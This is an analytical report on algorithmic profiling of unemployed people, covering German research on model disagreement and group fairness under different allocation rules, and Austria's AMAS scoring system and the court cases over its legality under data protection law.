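Random forest and gradient boosting were the most similar pair of models. Each was correct for 37 of every 100 episodes it ranked highest, but 21 of every 100 episodes on each model's list were missing from the other's. The test data contain 89,710 episodes from a 2% sample. Scaled up to the whole country, each list would include roughly 95,000 episodes a year that the other left out.

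People with extremely high scores probably appear on both lists, so most of the disagreement should concern people near the cut-off. Suppose one model ranks a woman 95th out of 1,000 and another ranks her 108th. If the service has 100 places, she gets one under the first model but not under the second. The models are so close in accuracy that the service has almost no reason to prefer one on that basis. Researchers call this disagreement between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity.

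The models also selected different kinds of people. The researchers measured how much each model relied on a predictor by shuffling that predictor's values and recording how far the ROC-AUC fell. Age was the most important predictor for random forest and gradient boosting. The two regression models relied more on how long a person had previously received unemployment benefits, worked or looked for a job. Under the 10% rule, plain logistic regression selected an older group than the other models did. Penalised regression selected a younger group with lower past wages than the two tree-based models did, and gradient boosting selected people who had spent more time in work than those selected by random forest. Under the 25% rule, both regression models flagged foreign nationals more often than the tree-based models did.

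A developer might choose between these models for technical reasons, such as a slightly higher score or a library that is easier to maintain, but the choice would also determine whether some of the places went to older or younger people. This moves discretion from the caseworker to a developer who does not meet the client. Bach and colleagues conclude that models meant to remove human discretion "may in fact be far less objective than one might think".

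Caseworkers also disagree with each other, and the public gets equally good value from two lists with the same number of correct flags. These are fair arguments for using a model at all, but they don't give the woman in 108th place a reason for her rejection that relates to her own situation. An employment service could reduce the problem by treating the cut-off as a range and having caseworkers interview everyone within it, though this would use some of the staff time that the scores were supposed to save.

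If several models are about equally accurate, a service can also choose the one that is easiest to explain. In 2016, penalised logistic regression found 35 true cases per 100 people flagged, compared with 37 for gradient boosting. Some services might accept the lower figure in return for weights that a caseworker could look up. However, the penalised model had 131 nonzero weights, so explaining a score to a client would take some work.

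### What the label leaves out

The models predict how long a person stays on the unemployment register, not how long they take to find a job. Kern and colleagues followed the legal definition of long-term unemployment. Under that definition, sickness, other interruptions of up to six weeks and participation in a support programme do not restart the twelve-month count. The rule on programmes stops an agency from making unemployment look shorter by sending people on courses. But it also means that someone who spends 14 months retraining as a nurse can count as long-term unemployed, even if the course was the best option for her.

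Kern and colleagues acknowledge that some people leave the register without a job. The German label counts them as successes if they leave within a year. If many people with similar records leave this way, the model gives low risk scores to others with such records. The researchers do not report how many episodes ended in employment, so the size of this error is unknown.

Short jobs also split long stretches of unemployment into separate episodes. A man might be unemployed for ten months, work in a warehouse for two, and then be unemployed for another ten. He has been out of work for 20 of 22 months, but the records show two episodes, neither of them long-term. The model can take the first episode into account when it scores the second, but it is still trained to predict "not long-term".

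The labels also depend on the help people received at the time. In the years the data cover, caseworkers gave special support to those they expected to be unemployed for more than 12 months. If that support worked, some of these people found jobs within a year, and the model learned from their records to rate similar people as low risk. An agency that allocated support by score could then withdraw it from the people it had been helping most. How serious this is depends on how well the support worked.

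Predicting whether a person finds a job within a fixed period would avoid some of these problems. The IAB records cover employment as well as unemployment, and van den Berg and colleagues used an outcome of this kind. But anyone who became self-employed or a civil servant would appear not to have found work, since the data omit both groups. Kern and colleagues list the outcome definition in their table of design decisions but note that they considered no alternative, so their results do not show whether a different definition would change which groups the models miss.

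## Germany: who is missed under each rule for allocating support

Kern and colleagues used one definition of long-term unemployment throughout but varied the rule for allocating support based on the models' scores. The rule largely determined how foreign nationals fared. When support went to the people with the highest scores, the models usually selected foreign nationals less often than Germans and missed more of those who became long-term unemployed. Both results reversed when support went to people in the middle of the range.

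### Three rules and four groups

Each rule starts from a ranking of all the unemployment episodes that began in one year. Of the 89,710 episodes in the 2016 test data, the top 10% rule flags 8,971 and the top 25% rule about 22,400. The medium-risk rule, which Kern and colleagues modelled on the Austrian system, flags the middle half of the ranking. They assume that a flag makes a person eligible for support, so anyone who became long-term unemployed without being flagged needed help and would not have been offered it.

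The medium-risk rule also allocates support to five times as many people as the top 10% rule, so a service with a fixed budget could not simply switch between them.

The researchers looked at women, non-Germans, non-German women and non-German men. They chose gender and nationality with reference to Article 3 of the German constitution, the country's main rule against discrimination. They added the two combined groups because an average for all non-Germans can hide opposite results for men and women.

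The study measured accuracy within each group by balanced accuracy and the F1 score. It measured gaps between groups by the statistical parity difference, the same difference among people with a high school diploma, and the false negative rate difference. Consistency measured whether people with similar records got the same classification. The 16 models and three allocation rules produced 48 sets of classifications for each test year.

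The 2024 article shows the group results only in charts, but the 2021 working paper by Kern and colleagues gives selection gaps for 2016 and each group's share of the episodes. These figures are enough to calculate how often each group was flagged.

### Accuracy by group

In both 2015 and 2016, the models were about as accurate for women as for job seekers overall, but less accurate for non-Germans and even less so for non-German men. In a 2023 summary, Kern and colleagues add that every type of model was less accurate for foreign nationals, with or without gender and nationality among the predictors, and with long or short training histories.

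Balanced accuracy was higher overall under the top 25% rule than under the top 10% rule, but it differed more between groups, especially with plain logistic regression. F1 scores differed considerably between groups with every model.

Part of the F1 gap would exist even if a model ranked both groups equally well, because the F1 score tends to fall when a group has a smaller share of true cases. In 2016, about 9% of non-German men's unemployment episodes became long-term, compared with 13% of all episodes. Balanced accuracy does not depend directly on the base rate, so the gap in that measure is better evidence that the models predict less accurately for foreign nationals.

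Kern and colleagues accept that small groups may provide less training data, but they consider unequal errors unfair, whatever the technical cause, when a service uses the predictions to make decisions about everyone.

### Whom each rule selects

The selection rates in the table are calculated from the share of all episodes that a rule flags, the group's share of episodes, and the gap in selection rates between groups. For example, the top 10% rule flags 10% of all episodes. Non-Germans had 20.5% of episodes in 2016, and the working paper reports that their selection rate was 6 percentage points lower than that of Germans. The rule therefore flagged about 5.2% of non-Germans' episodes and 11.2% of Germans' episodes.

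The table shows this calculation for the gradient boosting model, which Kern and colleagues trained on data from 2010 to 2015, without using gender or nationality. For the combined groups, the assumed comparison is with all other job seekers, which fits the published figures best. The published gaps are rounded, so the results may be off by about a point.

| Share of each group's episodes, 2016 | Became long-term | In top 10% | In top 25% | In middle half | In lowest quarter |
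|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12% | 9% | 22% | 51% | 27% |
| Women | 13% | 12% | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| Germans | 13% | 11% | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Non-Germans | 11% | 5% | 15% | 68% | 16% |
| Non-German men | 9% | 3% | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Non-German women | 15% | 9% | 25% | 62% | 13% |

Under the top 10% rule, non-Germans were less than half as likely as Germans to be selected, although the two groups' base rates were only about two percentage points apart. Non-German men had the lowest chance, at 3%. Under the medium-risk rule, 68% of non-Germans would be eligible, compared with 45% of Germans.

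The 2024 article describes the differences between women and men in 2015 as small, but in the 2016 figures they were not negligible. The top 25% rule selected women at a rate 7 percentage points higher than men, although women's base rate was only 1 point higher. This gap favours women because those selected are offered help.

A statistical parity difference near zero can also hide a disadvantage, because it compares selection rates and doesn't account for how often each group needs help. For non-German women, the difference was −1 point under the top 10% rule and about zero under the top 25% rule. They had the highest base rate in the table, so they needed help more often than other groups but were selected at about an average rate.

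Kern and colleagues conclude that the top 10% rule stays closest to the true group differences. This is correct in percentage points. The rate of long-term unemployment was 2 points lower among non-Germans than among Germans, while the share flagged was 6 points lower under the top 10% rule and 12 points lower under the top 25% rule. However, a rule that flags few people has less room to produce a large gap, and the order reverses when the groups are compared by ratio. Non-Germans became long-term unemployed 83% as often as Germans, but the top 10% rule flagged them 47% as often and the top 25% rule 56% as often. For all four types of model, the ratio is further from the true one under the stricter rule. A service that wanted to avoid giving foreign nationals too little support should therefore not rely on a strict cut-off.

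The direction of the gap also depends on capacity. If the service could help everyone outside the lowest-scoring quarter, it would reach about 84% of non-Germans and 73% of Germans. Kern and colleagues plotted the gap for every possible cut-off and found the same reversal. Non-Germans are reached less often than Germans when places are scarce, which is when a service has most reason to use scores.

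Plain logistic regression is the exception because it flagged non-Germans more often than Germans under the top 25% rule, by 1 percentage point. But it also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups under this rule, and many of its flags went to the wrong people.

### Whose long-term unemployment the models miss

Under both high-risk rules, the models missed a larger share of the long-term cases among non-Germans than among Germans. The gap was larger in 2016 than in 2015 and largest for non-German men. The article doesn't give the size of the gap, but the selection rates allow a rough estimate. The table below assumes that 37.4%, the overall figure for 2016, of the people flagged by the gradient boosting model in each group became long-term unemployed.

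| Per 10,000 new episodes, top 10% rule | Germans | Non-Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 7,950 | 2,050 |
| Become long-term | 1,056 | 227 |
| Flagged | 893 | 107 |
| Flagged and become long-term | 334 | 40 |
| Missed | 722 | 187 |
| False negative rate | 68% | 82% |

Precision probably varies between the groups, so the actual false negative rates may differ. But precision would have to vary a great deal to close the gap. About 62% of the non-Germans the model flagged would have to be true cases for it to miss non-Germans no more often than average.

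Under the medium-risk rule, the models missed long-term cases among Germans more often than among foreign nationals, which favoured foreign nationals. But the rule is not a good way to find people at risk, because the quarter of episodes with the highest scores contained 58% of all long-term cases, leaving at most 42% in the middle half. Per 10,000 episodes, the medium-risk rule would flag 5,000 and find at most 544 long-term cases, while the top 25% rule would flag 2,500 and find 739.

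A service that adopts the medium-risk rule expects support to work best for people in the middle, so the rule should be judged by how much people gain from support rather than by how many cases it misses. The audit has no data on those gains, so it cannot show whether the rule succeeds. Kern and colleagues therefore warn against reading the higher selection rate of non-Germans as an advantage. Programmes differ in their effects, some can lead people into a series of insecure jobs, and compulsory participation after a wrong forecast is a burden.

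### Why nearly equal outcomes led to unequal scores

The result is puzzling because outcomes in the training data were nearly balanced between groups, and none of the models behind the working paper's 2016 figures used gender or nationality as a predictor. Kern and colleagues attribute the gaps to predictors that correlate with gender and nationality. They also show that the scores of Germans and non-Germans have differently shaped distributions. In their 2023 summary, they attribute the gaps "in part" to systematic prediction error.

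These explanations describe how the gaps arise, but not why the models make more errors for foreign nationals. The selection rates suggest a possible reason. Only 15% of non-Germans are in the top quarter of the ranking and 16% in the lowest. Scores would cluster in the middle like this if the records contained too little information to tell people apart, as in the invented group Y. Many of the 157 predictors are probably zero or missing for recent immigrants. This explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers did not test whether people with short records have less varied scores, or whether the gap disappears when non-Germans are compared with Germans whose records are equally short.

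Changes over time may also have contributed. The group shares in the working paper allow base rates to be calculated for each year.

| Year | Non-German share of episodes | Became long-term, Germans | Became long-term, non-Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7% | 15% | 18% |
| 2012 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| 2014 | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| 2015 | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| 2016 | 21% | 13% | 11% |

For most of the training period, non-Germans were somewhat more likely than Germans to become long-term unemployed. A model that simply carried this pattern forward would have given them higher risk scores in 2016 and flagged them too often. The models did the opposite in most cases. The common account of biased training data, that past disadvantage raises a group's risk scores, therefore doesn't explain the German result by itself.

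The non-German group had also changed by 2016. Its share of new episodes was about twice the average in the training data, and the share of non-German men had risen from 4% in 2010 to 12%. Many non-Germans in 2016 were probably recent refugees, few of whom appeared in the training data. The fall in the group's base rate does not prove that its members found work faster, because people who leave the register without a job also count as successes.

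Training the models on only the most recent year of data made little difference to the gaps, although the researchers had thought it might reduce them. Under the top 25% rule, the gap narrowed from 12 to 8 points for gradient boosting, stayed at 13 for random forest, and grew from 9 to 10 for penalised logistic regression.

Comparing non-Germans' scores with how often they became long-term unemployed would help to decide between the possible causes. If those with a score of 0.2 became long-term unemployed more than 20% of the time, the scores would be too low for them and the model would be biased in the ordinary sense. If the figure was about 20%, the scores would be right on average but would distinguish too little between individuals. Kern and colleagues do not report this comparison. The cause matters because developers can correct scores that are too low by adjusting them, but they need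 better information, for example on language skills and work abroad, to distinguish better between individuals.

### Schooling and similar records

Some of the gap between groups might reflect differences in education, so the researchers also compared selection rates among only people with a high school diploma. For gradient boosting in 2016, the gap between non-Germans and Germans shrank from 6 to 3 percentage points under the top 10% rule and from 12 to 7 under the top 25% rule. Under the medium-risk rule it shrank only from 23 to 19. In the 2024 article the reduction was clearer for 2015 than for 2016. The gap between women and men under the top 25% rule went from 7 points in women's favour to 1 point against them.

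How far this excuses the models depends on whether schooling is an acceptable reason for unequal treatment. Someone who thinks it is would object only to the gap that remains after accounting for schooling. However, a single split by diploma ignores vocational training, which matters a great deal in the German labour market. Education records are also less reliable for newcomers, and people with unrecorded foreign diplomas would be missing from the comparison.

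To measure consistency, the researchers found the five episodes with the most similar records to each episode, ignoring gender and nationality, and calculated the share that the model had flagged. Consistency is 1 minus the average difference between this share and the episode's own classification, which is 1 if flagged and 0 if not. It equals 1 if every episode has the same classification as its five neighbours.

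In 2016, gradient boosting had a consistency of 0.93 under the top 10% rule, 0.89 under the top 25% rule and 0.77 under the medium-risk rule. Kern and colleagues conclude that the medium-risk rule makes it more likely that similar people receive different classifications. This is true, but much of the difference arises because the rules flag different numbers of people. If a service flagged a share *p* of people by lottery, the expected consistency would be 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.82 for 10%, 0.63 for 25% and 0.50 for half.

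The model's inconsistency was about 61% lower than a lottery's under the top 10% rule, 71% lower under the top 25% rule and 54% lower under the medium-risk rule. The medium-risk rule is still the worst, though by a smaller margin than in the raw scores. One reason may be that it has two cut-offs, so more people are close to one, where a small difference in the records changes the result.

The measure also depends on what counts as similar. The researchers did not rescale their predictors, so long durations probably affected which neighbours were chosen much more than yes-or-no predictors such as a vocational qualification.

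### Fair predictions and just allocation

Kern and colleagues treat prediction and allocation as separate steps. In their view, developers should aim for accurate predictions in every group, without forcing selection rates to be equal across groups. The service can then decide how to respond to real differences in risk. The researchers give the example of an agency meeting its legal duty to support women by using women's higher risk scores to direct more support to them. In the 2021 version, they also suggest that an agency might explicitly accept such predictions as part of affirmative action. They make no general recommendation on how to treat structural discrimination once an audit has found it.

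The separation draws on earlier work by three of the same researchers. In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) argue that the common measures of fairness do not address who should get how much. For example, if a service flagged nobody, its selection rates and false negative rates would be identical for every group, so the measures would show no unfairness even though nobody would get any help.

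*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) also separates prediction from decision but draws a different conclusion. It argues that calling a prediction fair is misleading unless one specifies how it will be used to make a decision, so fairness is a property of the whole system. The German results support this, because the same scores favour Germans under one rule and foreign nationals under another, and false negative rates cannot be calculated until someone sets a cut-off. Still, before anyone chooses a rule, developers can compare how well the scores rank people within each group and whether the scores are right on average. Poor accuracy for foreign nationals is worth fixing under any of the three rules.

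### Separate cut-offs for each group

A service could reduce the gap in missed cases by using a lower cut-off for non-Germans. In the example above, non-Germans accounted for 227 of the 1,283 long-term cases, or about 18%, but got 107 of the 1,000 places. Giving them a proportional share of 177 places would take 70 from the Germans with the lowest scores on the list. If 30% of those Germans and 25% of the non-Germans who replaced them would have become long-term unemployed, the service would find about 370 true cases instead of 374. The false negative rate would fall from 82% to 75% for non-Germans and rise from 68% to 70% for Germans.

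The argument for separate cut-offs is that they distribute errors much more evenly with a small loss of accuracy. If the model's scores for non-Germans are too low on average, there may be no loss at all, because a lower cut-off for them would correct that mistake.

But if the scores are right on average, some Germans would lose a place to people with a lower estimated risk under a separate cut-off for non-Germans. They could fairly ask why their nationality should count against them. The service would also have to decide which groups get their own cut-off. The top 10% rule selects non-German men far less often than non-German women, but the women also have a higher base rate, so one cut-off for all non-Germans would not suit both. Naturalised immigrants would face the German cut-off, though their records may be as short as those of non-Germans.

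Kern and colleagues object that separate cut-offs do not distinguish among the causes of a group's risk, and that someone still has to choose a principle of justice to decide which differences to offset. A lower cut-off for a group also does not improve the ranking within it. If short records are the problem, the service would offer more places to foreign nationals without knowing much better which of them need one. Interviewing people whose records are too short to score reliably might do more good, much as the Flemish service gives priority to people with too little data.

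The German audit did not test separate cut-offs or any other method of reducing bias, but Christoph Kern, who co-wrote it, later took part in an Austrian study that did. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) used records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna to rebuild the Austrian employment service's model, known as AMAS. They also trained their own logistic regression. Both models predict who will soon find work and therefore needs no support, so the harmful error is to predict a job for someone who does not find one.

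Both models made this error more often for women. Achterhold and colleagues then adjusted the predictions separately for women and men to make their error rates similar. For the rebuilt Austrian model, the gap between women and men in this error fell from 19 points to 4, and accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. They consider such losses of accuracy tolerable. But among people who did not find work, the share wrongly denied support, the mistake that hurts job seekers most, rose from 7% to 11% with the Austrian model and from 13% to 17% with the researchers' own model.

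The study examined gender, not citizenship, and its test set had only about 200 people. It therefore gives little indication of how separate cut-offs would work for foreign nationals in Germany, where the number of people flagged would be fixed, so flagging one person would mean leaving out another.

### Limits of the audit

The 2024 article often calls its non-German group "foreign-born", but the data record nationality, not place of birth. The group includes people born in Germany with a foreign passport and excludes immigrants who have become German citizens. It also puts a French engineer and a Syrian refugee in the same category, although their prospects probably differ greatly. The researchers regard their results as a possible lower bound on bias, since two yes-or-no attributes and their combination capture only some of the ways people are disadvantaged.

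The charts show how results vary across models and rules, but not how much they would vary between samples of job seekers. There were about 18,000 episodes among non-German job seekers in 2016, so chance is unlikely to explain the main pattern. The researchers did not examine regions or seasons separately, so the gaps may be larger in some places or months.

The most important missing comparison is with caseworkers, whose forecasts are not in the records. The audit therefore cannot show whether German offices already overlook foreign nationals more often than Germans, or by how much. A model that misses about 82% of long-term cases among non-Germans could still find more of them than caseworkers do. In the 2012 data, caseworkers rarely forecast long-term unemployment, but they may well have offered help to many people for other reasons. A fair comparison would need records of who was offered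 support, by nationality and gender.

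## Austria: the AMS system and its court case

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), built a scoring system and tried it out, whereas the German researchers only simulated one. Work on the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS, roughly "assistance system for labour market chances") began in 2016. AMS planned to make caseworkers use it from 1 January 2021, according to a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). In August 2020 the country's data protection authority banned the system, and the courts took five years to settle whether the ban was lawful.

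The number of registered job seekers rose from just under 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2017, while AMS's budget stagnated (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*). The state's auditors pressed for efficiency, and by February 2019 the labour ministry expected AMAS to save staff and money. AMS planned to spend most on people with medium prospects because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the others.

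### How AMAS sorted job seekers

A contractor, Synthesis, built AMAS with logistic regression. The data came from AMS's own records and from social insurance records of past jobs. The model used these inputs:

| Input | Categories |
|---|---|
| Gender | Female, male |
| Age | Under 30, 30 to 49, 50 and over |
| Citizenship | Austria, another EU country, a country outside the EU |
| Education | Compulsory school; apprenticeship or vocational school; upper secondary school or university |
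| Health impairment | Yes, no |
| Care duties | Yes, no (counted only for women) |
| Occupation | Production, services |
| Regional labour market | Five types of AMS office, by how many clients leave for work compared with how many register |
| Last four years | Time in work, number of earlier registrations, any registration longer than 180 days, courses and subsidised jobs |

The regional input is the only one that describes something other than the job seeker. Austrian law also allows AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but AMAS did not use such data.

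AMAS used coarse categories. A person with a bad back and a person with severe depression could both have a "yes" under health impairment, although different jobs would be closed to them. The system also had no information on motivation, addiction, debt or housing, which caseworkers were supposed to bring up in conversation.

AMAS made two predictions for each person. The short-term one was the probability of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within the next seven months, and the long-term one was the probability of at least 180 days within 24 months. Together they determined the person's group. The table also draws on AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a December 2019 guide that helped caseworkers answer clients' questions, and on the trade news site PPC Land's account of the last court ruling.

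| Group | Who belonged to it | What AMS offered |
|---|---|---|
| High | People with a short-term probability of 66% or more | Quick placement in a job, with little spending on programmes |
| Medium | Everyone else, including all under-18s and any under-25s who would otherwise be in the low group | The full range of services and programmes |
| Low | People with a long-term probability of 25% or less | Advice from an outside provider and most programmes, but no expensive specialised training |

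Synthesis fitted separate models for people with a complete four-year record and for three populations with gaps in their records (people with fragmented work histories, people with a "migration background", and young adults). Each of the four populations had models for 12 points in a spell of unemployment, from the first day to the 48th month. With two predictions at each point, that made 96 models. AMS recalculated the scores as the months passed, so a client could move to another group by staying unemployed.

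Synthesis and AMS gave different explanations of how the cut-offs were chosen. Synthesis wrote in 2018 that it had maximised the sum of two rates: among people who found work, the share the model had predicted would do so, and among people who did not, the share it had predicted would not. In April 2019 the head of AMS told Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment that the cut-offs were placed so that errors and unclear cases would tend to fall into the medium group. The second approach is better for job seekers, because someone wrongly placed in the medium group gets more support than planned, and only AMS bears the cost.

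### What the gender coefficient did

Synthesis published one of its models as an illustration. In that model, being a woman lowered the sum of the weights by 0.14. Because the formula is logistic, the effect on the probability depends on the person's starting probability. The table shows two invented pairs of people, and the two people in each pair differ only in gender. It applies the −0.14 to both predictions, although each of the 96 models had its own coefficients.

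| | Sum of weights | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term prediction, man | 0.75 | 67.9% | High |
| Short-term prediction, woman | 0.61 | 64.8% | Medium |
| Long-term prediction, man | −1.00 | 26.9% | Medium |
| Long-term prediction, woman | −1.14 | 24.2% | Low |

The coefficient never changes a probability by more than 3.5 percentage points, so it can change a person's group only near a cut-off. A man with a short-term probability between 66% and 69% is in the high group, while a woman with the same record is in the medium group and gets more support. But a man with a long-term probability between 25% and just under 28% is in the medium group, while a woman with the same record is in the low group and loses access to the most expensive training. Whether the coefficient helped or hurt women overall depends on how many of them were close to each cut-off.

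AMAS also counted care duties only for women, so a father's children did not affect his score, even if he was raising them alone. The head of AMS justified this by pointing out that care duties had barely affected men's chances in the data. That may be a fair description of most fathers, who often leave most of the care to someone else, but it is a poor one of a single father who has to collect his children from nursery at four o'clock.

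Because the weights add up, people with several disadvantages are most likely to fall below the lower cut-off. The AMS guide lists little schooling, a region with few vacancies, long unemployment, childcare and health problems as typical reasons for a low score. A 55-year-old woman with a health impairment in a region with few jobs could have several of these.

### The criticism

Allhutter and colleagues studied eight documents about AMAS, including letters from AMS to oversight bodies and the two papers by Synthesis. They had no access to the system or its data, so their criticism concerns the design and its likely effects.

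Allhutter and colleagues mainly object that AMAS would turn past disadvantage into less support. Women, people with health impairments and migrants have a harder time finding work, so the model lowers their scores, and those it lowers most end up in the group on which AMS planned to spend less. With less help, they would find fewer jobs, and when the developers refitted the model, the new data would seem to confirm their poor prospects. Allhutter and colleagues call this a feedback loop, although they expect its effects to vary because caseworkers can depart from the computed group.

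The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has observed it, since AMAS never got beyond a trial. Its strength depends on whether the withheld programmes would have worked. If expensive training does little for people with very poor prospects, as AMS believed, withholding it does them little harm and the loop is weak. In the German records, extra help for people with poor prospects may have had the opposite effect and made similar people look less at risk.

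The criticism is best supported on citizenship. AMS itself told the Ombud for Equal Treatment that a high proportion of refugees fell into the low group. Under AMAS, the outcome for refugees depended on the long-term prediction and on separate models for people with incomplete records. In the German audit, by contrast, a medium-risk rule selected foreign nationals more often than Germans.

The head of AMS argued that the system did not break anti-discrimination law because it did not use ethnic origin. Allhutter and colleagues reply that AMS never explained how it decided who had a "migration background", and that the category almost certainly overlaps with ethnic origin. They raise a similar concern about the regional input. If many members of a minority live near an AMS office with a poor placement record, that record lowers the score of everyone the office serves, including people who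 look for work across the city.

They also object to how AMS reported accuracy. For 2018, Synthesis published only precision, which ranged from 80% to 84% for the high group and from 81% to 91% for the low group. Two models with the same precision can perform very differently. Suppose 30 of 100 people belong in the high group. One model puts 30 people there, 24 of them correctly. Another puts 10 there, eight of them correctly. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first makes 12 mistakes and the second makes 24, because it misses 22 people who belong in the high group.

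In AMAS, however, overlooking someone who belongs in the high or low group does them no harm, because the medium group gets the most support. The harmful mistake is wrongly putting someone in either of those groups, and precision does measure this. Of every 1,000 people in the high group, 160 to 200 would not find even three months' work within seven months. Of every 1,000 in the low group, 90 to 190 would work for at least six months in the next two years, although AMAS had rated their chances as poor.

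The published figures are not detailed enough to show who these people were. Synthesis published separate precision figures for women and men, for three provinces, and for people with a migration background after six months of unemployment, but none for people with health impairments, people over 50, or migrants on the day they registered. The Viennese reconstruction of AMAS, in which wrong job predictions were more frequent for women, covers only people under 25.

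Austria's Ombudsman Board, which examines complaints about public administration, argued that if AMAS had correctly predicted that people in the low group would stay out of work, then the support AMS had been giving them had not improved their chances. AMS could take this as a reason to stop paying for programmes that did not work, or equally as a reason to look for better ones.

### How well the service's reply holds up

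AMS expected clients to accuse AMAS of discriminating against women, older people and people with disabilities. In its guide, it told caseworkers to answer that the system only reflects people's chances, including the effects of discrimination by employers, and that the discrimination therefore comes partly from the market. The head of AMS spoke of the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

This is a reasonable defence of the prediction. A model that ignored the disadvantages of women would overestimate their chances and put some of them in the high group, where they would get less help. But AMS also decided how to use the predictions, and market conditions did not require it to spend less on people with the lowest scores. Under a high-risk rule, AMS would have used the same scores to give those people priority. The model also represents the market only roughly. Employers in some occupations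 prefer women, but the published model deducts 0.14 for every woman.

AMS also stressed that caseworkers had the last word, and the guide says that their judgement always counts for more than the computer's. They had to discuss the result with the client, could put the client in a different group, and had to record any disagreement. These rules were the reason AMS eventually won in court, but they are weaker as protection against unfair treatment. The Ombudsman Board reported that caseworkers had tended to rate clients' chances lower than the software did. AMS's defenders took this as a sign that the software was less prejudiced. If caseworkers were more pessimistic, they might have moved as many people into the low group as out of it.

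Overriding a score also takes time, and the ministry wanted AMAS in order to save staff. A caseworker with a short appointment and a long queue has good reason to accept the computed group. Polish caseworkers could also change computed profiles, and there are figures on how often they did.

On women, AMS pointed to a policy that required it to spend equally on women and men. Such a quota could offset women's lower average score, because AMS would have to support enough women whatever the model predicted. However, Allhutter and colleagues report that the policy had ended by early 2020, before AMAS was due to become compulsory. A quota also fixes only the total for each gender, so it does not help refugees or people with health impairments. AMS could also meet it by supporting women in the medium group while those in the low group got no support.

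The strongest part of the reply is that the low group could still get most support, with access to 90% to 95% of measures according to PPC Land. Their scores did not affect their unemployment benefit, and AMS continued to send them vacancies. The outside provider offered them detailed advice, workshops, health services and help with applications. They had to attend an information day, but the rest was voluntary. Those who accepted saw their AMS caseworker less often, and those who declined had an appointment at least once every four months.

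AMS did not abandon the low group, and some of its members may have had more personal advice than before. But the figure of 90% to 95% appears to count kinds of measure, and the missing ones are the most expensive, so they could account for much more than 5% to 10% of the money. For example, a trained cook of 52 whose back no longer allows kitchen work could attend a workshop on writing applications, but could get a long retraining course only if the caseworker first changed her group. The critics are right that the low group got less access to such courses, the support that matters most to her.

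### The ban of 2020 and the first ruling

The data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 16 August 2020 it banned AMS from using AMAS as of 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then.

The authority argued that Austrian law set out AMS's tasks but did not authorise it to profile job seekers. In its view, a forecast, such as a 24% chance of finding lasting work, is new information about a person, beyond the age and schooling she gave AMS. The authority held that a statute would have to mention this "informational added value" explicitly.

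The authority's other main argument relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, for instance where a law allows such decisions and protects the people concerned. The authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers. But it considered the guidelines too weak a safeguard because outsiders could not enforce them, and it thought some caseworkers might base a decision on the score alone.

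AMS appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. The court found that the law on the employment service lists the data AMS may process to carry out its tasks. It saw no added value in the forecast, since a caseworker who weighs the same data also produces an assessment. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement, whereas AMS's guidelines required caseworkers to decide.

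The authority had warned that caseworkers with less time per client would routinely adopt the computed groups. The court replied that the lawfulness of the processing did not depend on whether AMS did enough to prevent misuse of the system. This made the case easy for AMS, because the court did not have to consider how caseworkers would behave in practice.

### The Supreme Administrative Court in 2023

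The authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on 21 December 2023. On the legal basis it sided with AMS.

Austrian data protection law requires explicit statutory authorisation when a public body interferes with someone's data while exercising official authority. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore had to decide whether AMS exercises such authority when it advises job seekers, and it looked at the legal powers the legislature had given AMS for this work. AMS exercises official authority when it decides on unemployment benefit, to which people have a legal right. But it has no power of compulsion when it advises them and draws up a support plan, so the court ruled that AMS does this work as a private body would and that the requirement for explicit authorisation did not apply.

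That left the general rules of the GDPR, which require the law to describe the public task clearly but not to name each way of processing data for it. The court found that the employment service law met this requirement. It also found the law sufficient for health data, whose processing requires a substantial public interest. The court considered getting people into work to be such an interest, and noted that AMS processed only data on health conditions that limit the work a person can do.

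The court treated advice as a private activity partly because nobody has a legal right to a particular support plan or measure. A client whom AMS refuses a course therefore cannot simply sue for a place, no matter how AMS reached that decision. Data protection law was one of the few ways to challenge the system from outside.

The court still annulled the 2020 ruling, which left Article 22 as the deciding issue. It had waited for the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret that article in a case about credit scores.

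### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to make future payments. Banks and other firms receive this score and use it to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person. In 2021 a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could count as an automated individual decision, even though the bank makes the final choice.

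The Court of Justice answered on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly, so calculating a score can itself be one if the firm that receives the score is largely guided by it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

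The 2020 ruling had found it sufficient that a person made the final decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score can fall under Article 22 even then, if the person mostly follows it. AMS both calculated the score and made the decision, so the test for AMAS became how far its own caseworkers would rely on the result.

The same test limits what people can demand. On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Administrative Court repeated the rule from its AMAS judgment in a credit case and overturned a decision that had favoured a man who wanted to know how an agency had scored him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019. The court required evidence of an actual decision that affected him. The lower court had found that such scores are an important factor for the agency's customers, but not that the company had made any particular decision about him. A job seeker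 who wanted the logic behind her score disclosed as part of an automated decision would probably have to point to a similarly concrete decision, such as AMS refusing her a course.

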